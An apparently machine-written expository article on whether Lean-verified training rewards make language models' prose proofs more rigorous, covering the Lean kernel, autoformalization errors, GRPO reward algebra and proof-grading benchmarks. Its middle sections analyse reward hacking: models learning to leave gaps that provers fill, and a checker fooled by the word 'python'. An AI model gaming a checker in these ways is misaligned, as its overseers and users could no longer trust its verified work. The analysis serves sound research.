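# Whether Lean-verified rewards make language models' natural-language proofs more rigorous

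## What a Lean-checked reward is and what rigor means in a written proof

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a formal language for stating and proving mathematics with a program that checks each proof. Leonardo de Moura began the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Developers now use Lean to train language models because it automatically shows whether a proof attempt has succeeded. A Lean-checked reward is a training reward that depends on Lean accepting a formal version of the model's answer, step or proof.

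Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, and so do language models when asked for one. The question is whether training with Lean rewards transfers, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If it does, a model that earns rewards from Lean should also write prose proofs with fewer unjustified steps and fewer errors. The answer depends on what Lean checks, which part of the model's output earns the reward, and what it means for prose to be rigorous.

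### Written proofs, formal proofs and the kernel

A written proof uses ordinary mathematical prose. Its author leaves out whatever the intended reader can supply, and a referee judges whether the proof includes enough. A formal proof is written in a language that a program can check, and it must be complete. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook by Lean's developers, requires every inference and every line of a calculation to be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately by the axioms.

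Users avoid writing at that level of detail by typing tactics, commands such as `simp` (simplify) or `induction`, which Lean expands into the full proof. A small program, the kernel, then checks the expansion. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, defines it as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models and formal mathematics, explains that a faulty tactic does not let a bad proof through because acceptance depends on the kernel. A single tactic can also prove a goal that would take a paragraph in a textbook, so a Lean proof may be complete even though its author never explained in words why the theorem is true.

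*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean's kernel checks only the proof's validity, and users still have to watch for `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof stand. The editor's check marks can appear beside a theorem that relies on a lemma containing `sorry`, so the user has to list the theorem's axioms to find the gap. Lean's developers recommend stricter checks for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, which they put in the same class as deliberately misleading ones.

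Autoformalization, the automatic translation of prose mathematics into a formal language, can change a problem's meaning. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, give two bad translations of a school problem that asks for a proof that a sequence is arithmetic. One lists the desired conclusion among the assumptions, so the theorem is provable but worthless. The other sums over the wrong range, so the resulting statement has no proof. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, first counted eight solved problems from the Putnam competition, then reduced the count to seven after learning that one had a faulty formal statement.

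Both groups test translations in two ways. Lean compiles the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof to check that it is well formed, and a language model judges whether it means the same as the original. Yu and colleagues train their translator on the sum of the two results. Only the compile test gives a certain result, so a Lean-checked reward for anything first written in prose also depends on how well a person or model judged the translation.

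### An example: 6 divides n³ − n

Take the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every positive integer n. A model might write:

> The expression n³ − n equals 0 for n = 1, 6 for n = 2, and 24 for n = 3. All of these are multiples of 6, so 6 divides n³ − n for every positive integer n.

The theorem is true and the arithmetic is right, but the text is not a proof. The same three values would equally well support the false formula n³ − n = 6(n − 1)², which holds at 1, 2 and 3 but fails at 4, where the left side is 60 and the right side is 54.

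A correct proof is no longer:

> Factor n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides the product.

In Lean, the theorem reads:

```lean
theorem six_dvd_cube_sub (n : ℤ) : (6 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 3 - n
```

The line declares an integer n and asserts that 6 divides n³ − n, so it covers every integer, not only the positive ones. *A Formal Proof That n⁵ − n Is Divisible by 30* (2026) gives a Lean proof that can be adapted here. It evaluates m⁵ − m for all thirty remainders modulo 30 with a single command, `decide`, then uses a library lemma to get divisibility for every integer. The same plan works for n³ − n with six remainders. At n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, n³ − n equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all divisible by 6, and its remainder on division by 6 depends only on the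 remainder of n. The three-value text lacks that last fact and the values for remainders 0, 4 and 5.

The choice of integers over natural numbers matters because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 8 gives 0. If the expression were reversed and written as n − n³ over the natural numbers, it would equal 0 for every n, and one could prove in Lean that 7 always divides it. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) includes a valid machine-found proof of an International Mathematical Olympiad problem whose formal statement this convention had made too easy.

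The file still compiles if either paragraph of prose is added above the Lean theorem as a comment, because comments never reach the kernel. Lean certifies that 6 divides n³ − n in both cases, but it doesn't check the prose. Even the good paragraph's argument is unchecked, because it factors n³ − n, while the formal proof goes through remainders.

Lean's verdict bears on a written proof only if the formal proof follows the same argument. *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalizes research mathematics, tests this separately. Its instructions require each intermediate lemma of the written proof to reappear in Lean with a matching statement, and the main proof to use it where the original does. Automation may finish a step that the original also treats as routine, but replacing the whole argument with a brute-force `decide` fails the test. By that standard, the remainder check does not formalize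 the factoring proof. The three-value text has no faithful formalization that compiles, because no rule of inference leads from three instances to all n.

### Gaps, hand-waving and false claims

A written proof is rigorous to the degree that it is free of gaps, hand-waving and false claims. A gap is a step asserted without adequate justification, whether or not the step is true. The last sentence of the three-value text is a gap with a true conclusion. A forgotten case is also a gap. Hand-waving is suggesting an argument without stating anything definite enough to check, as in "the factors of n³ − n are spread out so that a 2 and a 3 always turn up". A reader who already knows the factoring proof will accept that sentence because it hints at the proof. A false claim is a step that is untrue, such as n³ − n = 6(n − 1)².

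All three occur in practice. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) collected proofs that language models wrote in prose and sorted the errors into classes, including claims unsupported by the preceding steps, missing cases, and faulty algebraic identities. In one proof of an inequality, the model states a long identity and adds that the reader can check it by expanding both sides, but one coefficient is wrong, so the two sides are not equal.

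Reasonable conventions differ on when a step is adequately justified. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a widely used set of step-labelled solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The stricter convention produces some debatable verdicts. One LeanPRM problem is to prove that among any 1985 distinct natural numbers with all prime factors below 26, some four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. The model's proof uses induction, in one long sentence, to conclude that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 disjoint pairs whose products are squares. The matching Lean step failed, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues class the sentence as an unjustified assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, two commercial models that they tried as graders, accepted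 every step. The sentence does name its base case and inductive step, and the count is correct because removing one pair lowers n by 2 and the bound by 1, so many referees would accept it.

A proof without gaps or false claims has a true conclusion, but a worthless argument can also reach a true conclusion, as in the three-value example. So a reward that depends only on the conclusion cannot distinguish a rigorous proof from a flawed one that reaches the same conclusion.

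### Four places where Lean enters training

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several attempts at a problem, a scoring rule scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. A verifiable reward comes from an external check, such as running a program or comparing an answer with the known one, rather than from the opinion of a person or another model. The most common verifiable reward in mathematics is the final-answer reward, which depends only on whether the last line of a solution is right. Training can use Lean at four points, and what is rewarded differs at each.

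(a) *A formal proof that the model writes.* Lin and colleagues had a model write 16 Lean proofs for each of 1.78 million formal statements, then trained the next version of their prover on the proofs that Lean accepted. They repeated the cycle eight times and also tried adding reinforcement learning. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also falls in this category. The reward here depends on the Lean code. If the model writes a prose plan first, the plan affects the reward only through the code that follows, so the three-value text followed by the remainder proof would get full reward.

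(b) *The final answer of a prose solution.* *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean when no answer key is available. The model attempts each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the candidate, and the system tries once to certify it in Lean. If certification succeeds, every attempt that ended in that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. If it fails, either because the answer is wrong or because the translation or proof search failed, the attempts that gave the most common answer are penalized, and the others earn more or less depending on how much they agree with each other. Only the final answer of each solution affects its reward. If the divisibility claim were recast as a question, asking for the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every positive n, both paragraphs would end in 6 and earn the same reward.

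(c) *Each written step.* Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, use a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. They first asked the model for a Lean proof after every sentence, but few of these compiled, and those that did relied on generic tactics and diverged from the prose. They then had the model write a simpler record beside each sentence, giving the formal conclusion, the logical rule and the earlier steps it depends on. An automated prover checks whether the conclusion follows. The reward is 1.0 for a right answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a right answer if any step fails, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the proper format.

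The reward is based on the records. Chen, Zhou and Zhang concede that the prose can be unsound even when the chain is fully verified, because the records may not cover everything the sentences claim. In the three-value text, the last record would list the three computed cases as premises and the general theorem as the conclusion. A checker with only simple rules would reject that step and keep the reward at 0.3, but a strong prover might prove the theorem on its own and pass the step.

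(d) *Data for a learned verifier.* Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have a model write each step as both a sentence and a Lean command, without seeing the compiler's output. Sentences before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones are labelled "incorrect". A second language model discards attempts that failed only because of formal syntax. The labelled sentences are then used to train a verifier, a model that finds errors in written proofs without seeing any Lean. The verifier is rewarded for matching the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave using it to reward a proof-writing model to future work. In such a scheme, the reward would be for the prose itself, but a learned model would judge it instead of Lean.

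The weak point here is that Lean doesn't check whether a sentence matches the command paired with it. If a model wrote "so 6 divides n³ − n for every n" and paired it with the remainder check, Lean would accept the command. Only the second model, which also compares the sentences with the formal proof, could keep the bad sentence from being labeled "correct".

### The comparison that would answer the question

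Suppose a developer trains two copies of the same model on the same problems for the same number of updates, but uses a Lean-checked reward for only one. Both copies then write prose proofs of theorems that neither has seen, and graders who do not know which copy wrote which proof count the gaps, hand-waving and false claims. A lower count for the Lean-trained copy would be direct evidence that the reward made its prose more rigorous. Comparing finished models from different laboratories cannot show this, because the models also differ in size, data and much else.

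The theorems should take the form "prove that", so that a model cannot get credit for a correct final answer without a correct argument. A model trained on Lean may also use words like "tactic" or `linarith` (a Lean command for linear arithmetic), which could reveal its training to graders who are meant to be blind to it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues regenerate any proof in their data whose prose contains such words, and the same filter would work here.

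It is hard to compare two models that differ only in their reward. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues came close for verifiers by giving their model and a comparison model the same starting point, training recipe and 500 updates. But the comparison model learned from human labels on solutions to problems with a short final answer, and nobody trained a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of their gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from practice on proofs. Tests of proof writers face the same problem, since a model that trains on theorems practices proving and one that trains on final answers does not. The fairest control is therefore a copy of the model that trains on the same theorems but gets its reward from a language model's grade. Graders should also report false claims and skipped steps separately, since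 a model could learn to make fewer false claims and still skip the same steps.

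## How a reward from Lean could improve written proofs, and why it might not

A reward from Lean could make written proofs more rigorous because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. A written proof with an invalid step should therefore fail a check that runs through Lean. Training makes failed attempts less likely, along with the habits that led to them, such as checking three examples instead of proving the general claim. The same network writes both the Lean and the prose, so if it learns to cover every case in one format, it may also do so in the other.

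Such a check could help human authors too. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research papers with the author's help, notes that an author can proofread several times and still miss a boundary case or an unstated assumption.

However, a written proof must go through a translator and a prover before Lean can check it, and errors in those steps let some flawed proofs pass and cause some sound ones to fail. Simple algebra shows how strongly the reward still favors rigor despite these errors. Experiments are needed to show whether habits carry over between formats.

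### How GRPO turns a check into pressure

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training on such rewards. DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in prose, and for a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which writes Lean, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a check gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The advantage of that answer is

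Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Only differences within the group count. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, observe that such groups are common even when the check is correct.

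Let s be the chance that a sound written proof passes the check, and g the chance that a proof with a gap passes. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a share h of the group is sound, the average reward is r̄ = hs + (1 − h)g. A sound proof's expected reward is (1 − h)(s − g) above that average, and the expected reward of a proof with a gap is h(s − g) below it. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is close to √(r̄(1 − r̄)), so the expected advantages of the two kinds of proof differ by (s − g)/σ.

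Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for rewards that are sometimes wrong. In their model, flawed answers die out during training if s − g (known in statistics as Youden's index) is positive, drift if it is zero, and take over if it is negative. They tested the theory on programming tasks, but the algebra also applies if "good" means a sound written proof.

If half the proofs in a group are sound, with s = 0.6 and g = 0.05, the average reward is 0.325 and σ is about 0.468. A sound proof then has an expected advantage of (0.6 − 0.325)/0.468, or about 0.59, compared with 1 under a perfect check. If g rises to 0.5 and s stays at 0.6, the average becomes 0.55, σ becomes 0.497, and the expected advantage of a sound proof falls to about 0.10.

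These values are invented, but a step check could easily produce them. If a proof has ten sound steps and each passes 95% of the time, the whole proof passes about 60% of the time. If one step is a gap instead, the chance g that the proof passes is about 0.05 when the check passes the gap 8% of the time, and about 0.5 when it passes the gap 79% of the time.

A final-answer check gives s = g whenever the flawed proof reaches the right answer. It therefore discourages only flaws that make the answer wrong, and it can't discourage any in "prove that" problems, which have no final answer to check. Gupta and Joshi likewise count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, even if the checker did exactly what its programmer intended. In *JURY-RL*, Chen and colleagues certify the answer in Lean instead of using an answer key, but s still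 equals g because all attempts with the most common answer get the same verdict.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

In the theory of Rad and colleagues, noise slows learning without changing where it ends, and training needs roughly twice as many steps at s − g = 0.5. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checks this prediction using unit tests that accept some buggy programs. As the theory predicts, the share of wrong programs did not rise in any of three model families, but it fell in only one. In the other two it stayed flat, even when training continued to twice the original length.

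The theory also requires that the model sometimes writes a sound proof of a theorem, since otherwise the update has no sound proof to reinforce. If sound proofs are rare, wrongly accepting flawed ones does more damage than wrongly rejecting sound ones. Suppose one proof in ten is sound. A check that rejects 10% of sound proofs and accepts no flawed ones separates sound from flawed proofs by 3.1 in expected advantage. A check that accepts every sound proof and 10% of flawed ones separates them by only 2.3, although s − g is 0.9 in both cases.

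An experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, 10% false rejections lowered average accuracy from 48.4% to 47.8%, and 10% false acceptances lowered it to 46.8%. The benchmarks do not grade the reasoning, so this is evidence only about the training signal.

All of this treats errors as random. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In another experiment, accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python".

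A model could learn to exploit most errors in checking written proofs, because these errors depend on what the proof leaves out. It could learn which gaps a prover reliably fills and keep leaving them.

### How a flawed proof passes

The Lean kernel rejects invalid inferences, so when a flawed written proof passes, some step between the prose and the kernel has supplied what the prose lacked.

Often that is the prover. In the n³ − n example, a strong prover can prove the last sentence of the three-value text by checking the six remainders, so the gap passes every time. The problem is general in mathematics, because a true step follows from the theorem's assumptions and the axioms, whatever the writer said just before it. With a strong prover and a large library, the check therefore tests whether a step is true rather than whether it follows from the text. Better provers still catch false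 claims, but they let more gaps through.

Suppose half the proofs in a group are sound and pass 60% of the time, a quarter contain a false claim and pass 5% of the time, and a quarter have a gap but a true conclusion and pass 50% of the time. The expected advantages are then about 0.33 for the sound proofs, −0.78 for those with a false claim and +0.13 for those with a gap. Training reinforces the proofs with gaps because they do better than the group's average. It starts to discourage them only once false claims have become scarce, and then only weakly. So a Lean-checked reward should reduce false claims well before it reduces gaps, if it reduces gaps at all.

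Logic puzzles are an easier case, because their premises are arbitrary facts about invented people, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from the cited premises usually can't be derived some other way. Even there, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks. The model records each step with the same parts as in the work of Chen, Zhou and Zhang. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the statements the step cites, and a second check tests whether the named rule yields it. A step that follows, but not by the named rule, gets 0.3 instead of 1.0, so a step can't earn full reward just because the solver found another way to derive it. Doing the same for written mathematics would require a list of permitted moves, and "factor the expression" or "by symmetry" is much harder to define precisely than a rule of predicate logic.

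The translator can also turn a false step into a provable statement, which Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call silent correction. In *FaithformBench*, they altered correct reasoning steps to make them false and ran both versions through eight translators. One correct step assumed 3ˣ = 5 and contained the number 45, which they changed to 51. The translator Kimina made x a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step was provable. All four translators fine-tuned for Lean made many silent corrections, and the ones that best preserved correct steps made the most. The other four, which were general-purpose models, made significantly fewer.

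Some pipelines repair proofs on purpose:

- The prompt in *AIProver* includes an instruction to prove a step "some other way" if it does not translate directly.
- The pipeline in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) rewrites proofs that lack rigor before translating them. For some number theory problems, its prompt recommends ignoring the original argument and enumerating cases.
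- Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *PROOFBRIDGE*, count a translation as correct if Lean accepts the proof and the formal theorem matches the original theorem, whether or not the formal proof follows the written one.

These choices make sense when the goal is a formal theorem. In a reward, they would give the model credit for the pipeline's repairs. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks a person's written proof as they work, lists avoiding silent repair among the requirements for a faithful translation.

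Mistranslated statements raise g too. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, describe a problem in which children share 12 candies and each gets 4. The translator kept only the condition that the answer divides 12. Lean therefore accepted both 3 and 6, so a flawed solution that ends in 6 would pass.

A stricter translator can bring g down. The system in *Theoria* (2026), which checks prose answers, requires every premise to appear in its own justified step before another step uses it, and its translator may reject a solution that makes an unjustified leap. A developer could also give the prover only weak tactics and little time, so that it can finish routine algebra but cannot prove a theorem from scratch. Both measures also make sound proofs fail more often.

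### How a sound proof fails

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) note that a correct answer can end up without a Lean proof because the formal statement is malformed, the library lacks a fact, or the prover runs out of time. On 500 competition-style problems with a 7-billion-parameter translator, they obtained a Lean proof of some answer for only 28%, and a manual audit judged about 43% of those proofs faithful to the problem. Multiplying the two rates gives a faithful proof for about one problem in eight. A translator specialized for provers raised the 28% to 79%, so s depends heavily on the tools.

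Harder mathematics lowers s further. On an integral problem in *MathCoPilot* (2026), three models all found the correct argument, using Laplace's method (a technique for approximating integrals), but all three Lean files still contained `sorry`. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collects 4,076 places where a faithful formalization had to depart from its prose source. Training on Lean code from such projects raised the share of test tasks in which the model completed the proof from 11% to only 20%. A reward that treated each failure as a flaw in the prose would mostly penalize sound arguments.

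A low s preserves the pressure toward rigor as long as g is lower, but proof length can reverse that pressure. Suppose again that each sound step passes 95% of the time and that the reward requires every step to pass. A careful proof with twenty steps passes about 36% of the time. A terse version with ten steps, one of which is a leap that the prover fills 79% of the time, passes about 50% of the time. In a group split evenly between them, the careful proof has an expected advantage of −0.14, so the model learns to leap. Rewarding the share of steps that pass, or allowing several attempts at each step, would reduce the penalty on length, though extra attempts also help the prover fill gaps.

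### Lean wants more detail than readers do

Even with a perfect check, a model might learn the wrong style. In *Thinking Machines*, their review of mathematical reasoning in language models, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) emphasize that even highly rigorous written proofs omit a great deal of logical detail that a formal version needs. A model that applied Lean's standard to prose might stop to prove that 2 and 3 have no common factor, which a referee would find tiresome.

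But the detail in a Lean proof does not have to appear in the prose. Lean's tactics can check steps at roughly the level of detail of a textbook proof. Formal detail also compresses well. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) describes a method that turns each formal step into a sentence and then summarizes repeatedly. The resulting proofs were readable and kept 86% of the key points, though a referee would want to know which ones were missing.

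Pedantry is a smaller fault than a gap if the extra sentences supply missing justifications. Graders could check this by marking both needless steps and gaps in proofs from a Lean-trained model and its control. If the Lean-trained proofs are longer and have just as many gaps, the objection is right.

### The reward may never reach the prose

When a reward goes to Lean code, nobody grades the prose plan before it. Zhang and colleagues go further and assign credit only to the tokens of the structured steps, so the free-form analysis before them is neither checked nor directly rewarded. Asperti and colleagues regard written and formal mathematics as fundamentally different domains. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning can suppress reasoning behavior a model already had, so training on Lean could make the prose worse.

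In the standard form of GRPO, though, the reward does apply to the plan. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token of an answer gets the same value, so a successful Lean proof makes the plan before it more likely, along with the code. Plans also affect the code. In the *MathCoPilot* experiments, models that wrote a prose proof before translating it produced valid Lean proofs in 20 of 63 attempts, compared with 10 of 63 for models that did not.

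That comparison is between a plan and no plan, so it doesn't show whether a sound plan helps more than a vague one that names the right idea. The reward's pressure toward rigorous prose depends on that difference. Let s be the chance that the Lean code works after a sound plan, and g the chance that it works after a plan with a gap. One can measure both without training anything by giving a prover sound plans and the same plans with one justification deleted, then comparing how often its Lean proofs succeed. If s equals g, the reward puts no pressure on the plan to be rigorous, however many tokens it applies to.

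### A model can be rigorous in Lean and loose in prose

A language model may write careful Lean but careless proofs in words. Requests for Lean and requests for written proofs prompt different styles, and a reward on the Lean does not require the model to use the same style for both. The two formats can diverge even within one answer, as they did for the small model of Chen, Zhou and Zhang.

The best reply is that some of the work is the same in Lean and in prose. To prove in Lean that 6 divides n³ − n, a model has to find an argument that covers every n, and it can then write that argument in words. This is plausible, but it assumes that the model's errors in prose come from not having the argument. If the model has the argument but leaves it out, better Lean proofs will not help. A developer could keep the model from learning separate styles by having it write only prose and using another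 system to translate that prose into Lean. This would bring back all the problems of the translator silently repairing the proof.

Researchers could test which account is right by asking the same model, before and after training, for both a Lean proof and a written proof of each theorem in a test set. If, for the theorems it proves in Lean, its written proofs still skip cases that the Lean proofs handle, and do so no less often than before training, then its habits in Lean are not carrying over to its written proofs. Theorems from areas that Lean's library covers poorly would be a harder test. The model cannot have practiced much in Lean on those areas, so fewer gaps in its written proofs there would be good evidence that it learned something general about justifying its steps.

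## How rigor is measured

Counting the gaps in a written proof requires deciding which steps lack a reason they need. Researchers hire experts to do this or use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's writing. Both are less exact than Lean's check of a formal proof, and their errors can hide the effect of a training reward.

Lean success rates can't replace human grades. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *LEAP* that on the easier half of a set of 60 olympiad problems, human graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose proofs 55.2% of the points, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a working Lean proof in only 4.6% of its attempts.

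### Scoring the whole proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad grades each solution from 0 to 7 in whole points. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts grade language models' proofs on the same scale. A complete and rigorous proof earns 7, one with minor errors 6, one with a few relevant results 1, and one with nothing useful 0, though graders may also give the scores in between. Luong and colleagues prefer points to a pass-or-fail grade because grading prose is partly subjective. Two experts can disagree about whether a claim has enough support, and their disagreement matters less on a finer scale.

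In one problem, OpenAI's o3 had to find all strictly increasing functions g from the real numbers onto the real numbers with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. It tried linear functions, found g(x) = 5x, and declared this the only solution. The answer is right, so a final-answer reward would give full credit. But o3 never ruled out nonlinear functions, so its proof would earn few or no points in a competition.

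Luong and colleagues also built IMO-GradingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 graded proofs for testing judges. Internal Google DeepMind models wrote the proofs for 30 hard problems, and human experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. A judge sees only the problem and the proof, and must decide whether the experts' score was 7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, or 0.

Points measure mathematical ability as well as rigor. A model that proves a small partial result with no gaps gets at most 1 point, and a model that learns a new technique gets more points without becoming more careful. A rise in points after training with Lean would therefore show that the proofs had improved, but not that the model had stopped skipping steps.

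### Marking each step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level training find the earliest wrong step in solutions by 12 language models. The problems range from grade school to olympiad level, and most have a short final answer. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts gave it the same label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, which left 3,400.

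The solutions discarded from ProcessBench are probably the borderline ones, so judges may look more accurate on it than they would on a model's unfiltered output. Experts often disagreed at first even about the solutions that were kept. On the hardest problems, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions.

The marks also show that a correct final answer is a poor guide to rigor. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set contained a wrong step.

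*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains marks for every step of a proof, not only the first wrong one. Its 52 annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. They marked each step correct or incorrect. A step that builds on an incorrect one is also incorrect, and a solution is correct only if all its steps are. The share of correct steps can therefore be much higher than the share of correct solutions. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were.

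Neither the ProcessBench marks nor the Hard2Verify marks give the number of gaps. ProcessBench annotators stop at the first error. In Hard2Verify, a gap in the second of ten steps can make nine steps incorrect, but the same gap in the last step affects only one. Some faults also belong to no step. According to the instructions for Hard2Verify annotators, when a proof leaves out a case, the text contains no concrete step to mark.

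### When a missing reason counts as an error

Annotators need a rule for steps that are true but lack a reason. ProcessBench accepts such a step unless the missing reason affects the solution's validity, whereas Pandit and colleagues require each step to follow from earlier correct steps. If a step cites a theorem, their annotators check that the theorem's conditions hold. When a model writes that case 2 follows by a similar argument, the annotator must check whether the argument carries over. If it does, the model gets credit for work that the annotator did, much as a strong prover can fill a gap in a proof during a Lean check.

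Labels that come from Lean can be stricter. Suppose a model is proving that 6 divides n³ − n. It writes "n³ − n is even" without giving a reason and pairs the sentence with `omega`, a Lean command for linear arithmetic over the integers. The sentence is true and most readers could supply the reason, but `omega` cannot prove it because n³ is not linear. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use a second model to screen out purely formal failures, and it should discard this attempt. If it instead classifies the sentence as an unjustified assumption, the sentence gets the label "incorrect".

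An audit by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggests that their pipeline often flags sound steps as unjustified assumptions. They showed Claude Opus 5 a sample of 30 flagged steps without the labels, and it judged 13 of them correct and justified. They attribute such cases mostly to sound steps whose Lean versions failed for formal reasons. Some of the 13 may be real gaps that Claude Opus 5 missed.

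The rule for marking errors can determine an experiment's result. For example, training with Lean might teach a model to justify a step by adding "because n³ and n are both even or both odd". Annotators who mark every unsupported step would then find fewer errors than before, while annotators who follow the ProcessBench rule might find no change.

### How often model judges are right

The usual measure of a judge is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs it accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 50%. Under ordinary accuracy, a judge that rejects everything would get about 70% on IMO-GradingBench, where only about 30% of the proofs earned full marks.

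Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models as judges of proofs in 2026. On IMO-GradingBench, they counted a proof as sound only if the experts gave it 7 points, so a judge that accepted a proof with one small slip was counted as wrong. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy on whole proofs, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | IMO-GradingBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
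| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 86.0% |

Small verifiers trained on Lean labels scored lower than all four on both benchmarks.

It is hard to tell from these figures how much judges have improved. In 2025 the most accurate judge on IMO-GradingBench was o3 at 54.0%, but it had to choose among four classes, where guessing gives about 25%. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues measured 89.7% for GPT-5 in 2025, higher than the score of any of the four newer models. They wrote their prompt for that benchmark, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used one prompt layout for all their benchmarks, so the difference may come from the prompts.

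The average can also hide a large gap between how often a judge accepts sound solutions and how often it rejects flawed ones. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted 85.7% of the sound solutions and rejected 93.7% of the flawed ones, while the weaker GPT-4.1 accepted 97.6% and rejected 20.3%. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the models they tested, with the weakest judges approving nearly every step. Even ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which they call a relatively strong open-source verifier, approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one value. The text that checks n³ − n at 1, 2 and 3 has the same fault.

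Agreement among judges is weak evidence that a proof is sound. All four commercial models mislabeled the same 26 of the 200 proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues held out for testing. One of these proofs has to produce two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero. Each of its steps is fine on its own, and all four models accepted every step, but the proof is incomplete because it stops at step 19 without producing either number.

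Luong and colleagues report better results for a grader that they built from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average scores for 14 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the human averages on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. But the models' human scores on the harder problems ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%, and a grader that ranks such different models correctly may still be unable to distinguish two copies of one model that differ only in the reward used to train them. Luong and colleagues also report that the grader tends to score too high. For example, it missed the invalid inference of B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C.

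Some scores do not test validity. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) compare the answer a model draws from the reasoning alone with the answer it gives when it also sees the question. They concede that reasoning with missing steps can score well. Soundness scores do test validity. They measure the share of outputs that have a right answer and reasoning that a judge finds valid, so they are only as reliable as the judge.

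### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Take a judge that accepts 85% of sound proofs and 15% of flawed ones, so that its balanced accuracy is 85%, about the best in the table. If a share p of a model's proofs is sound, the judge marks this share as sound:

0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.70p

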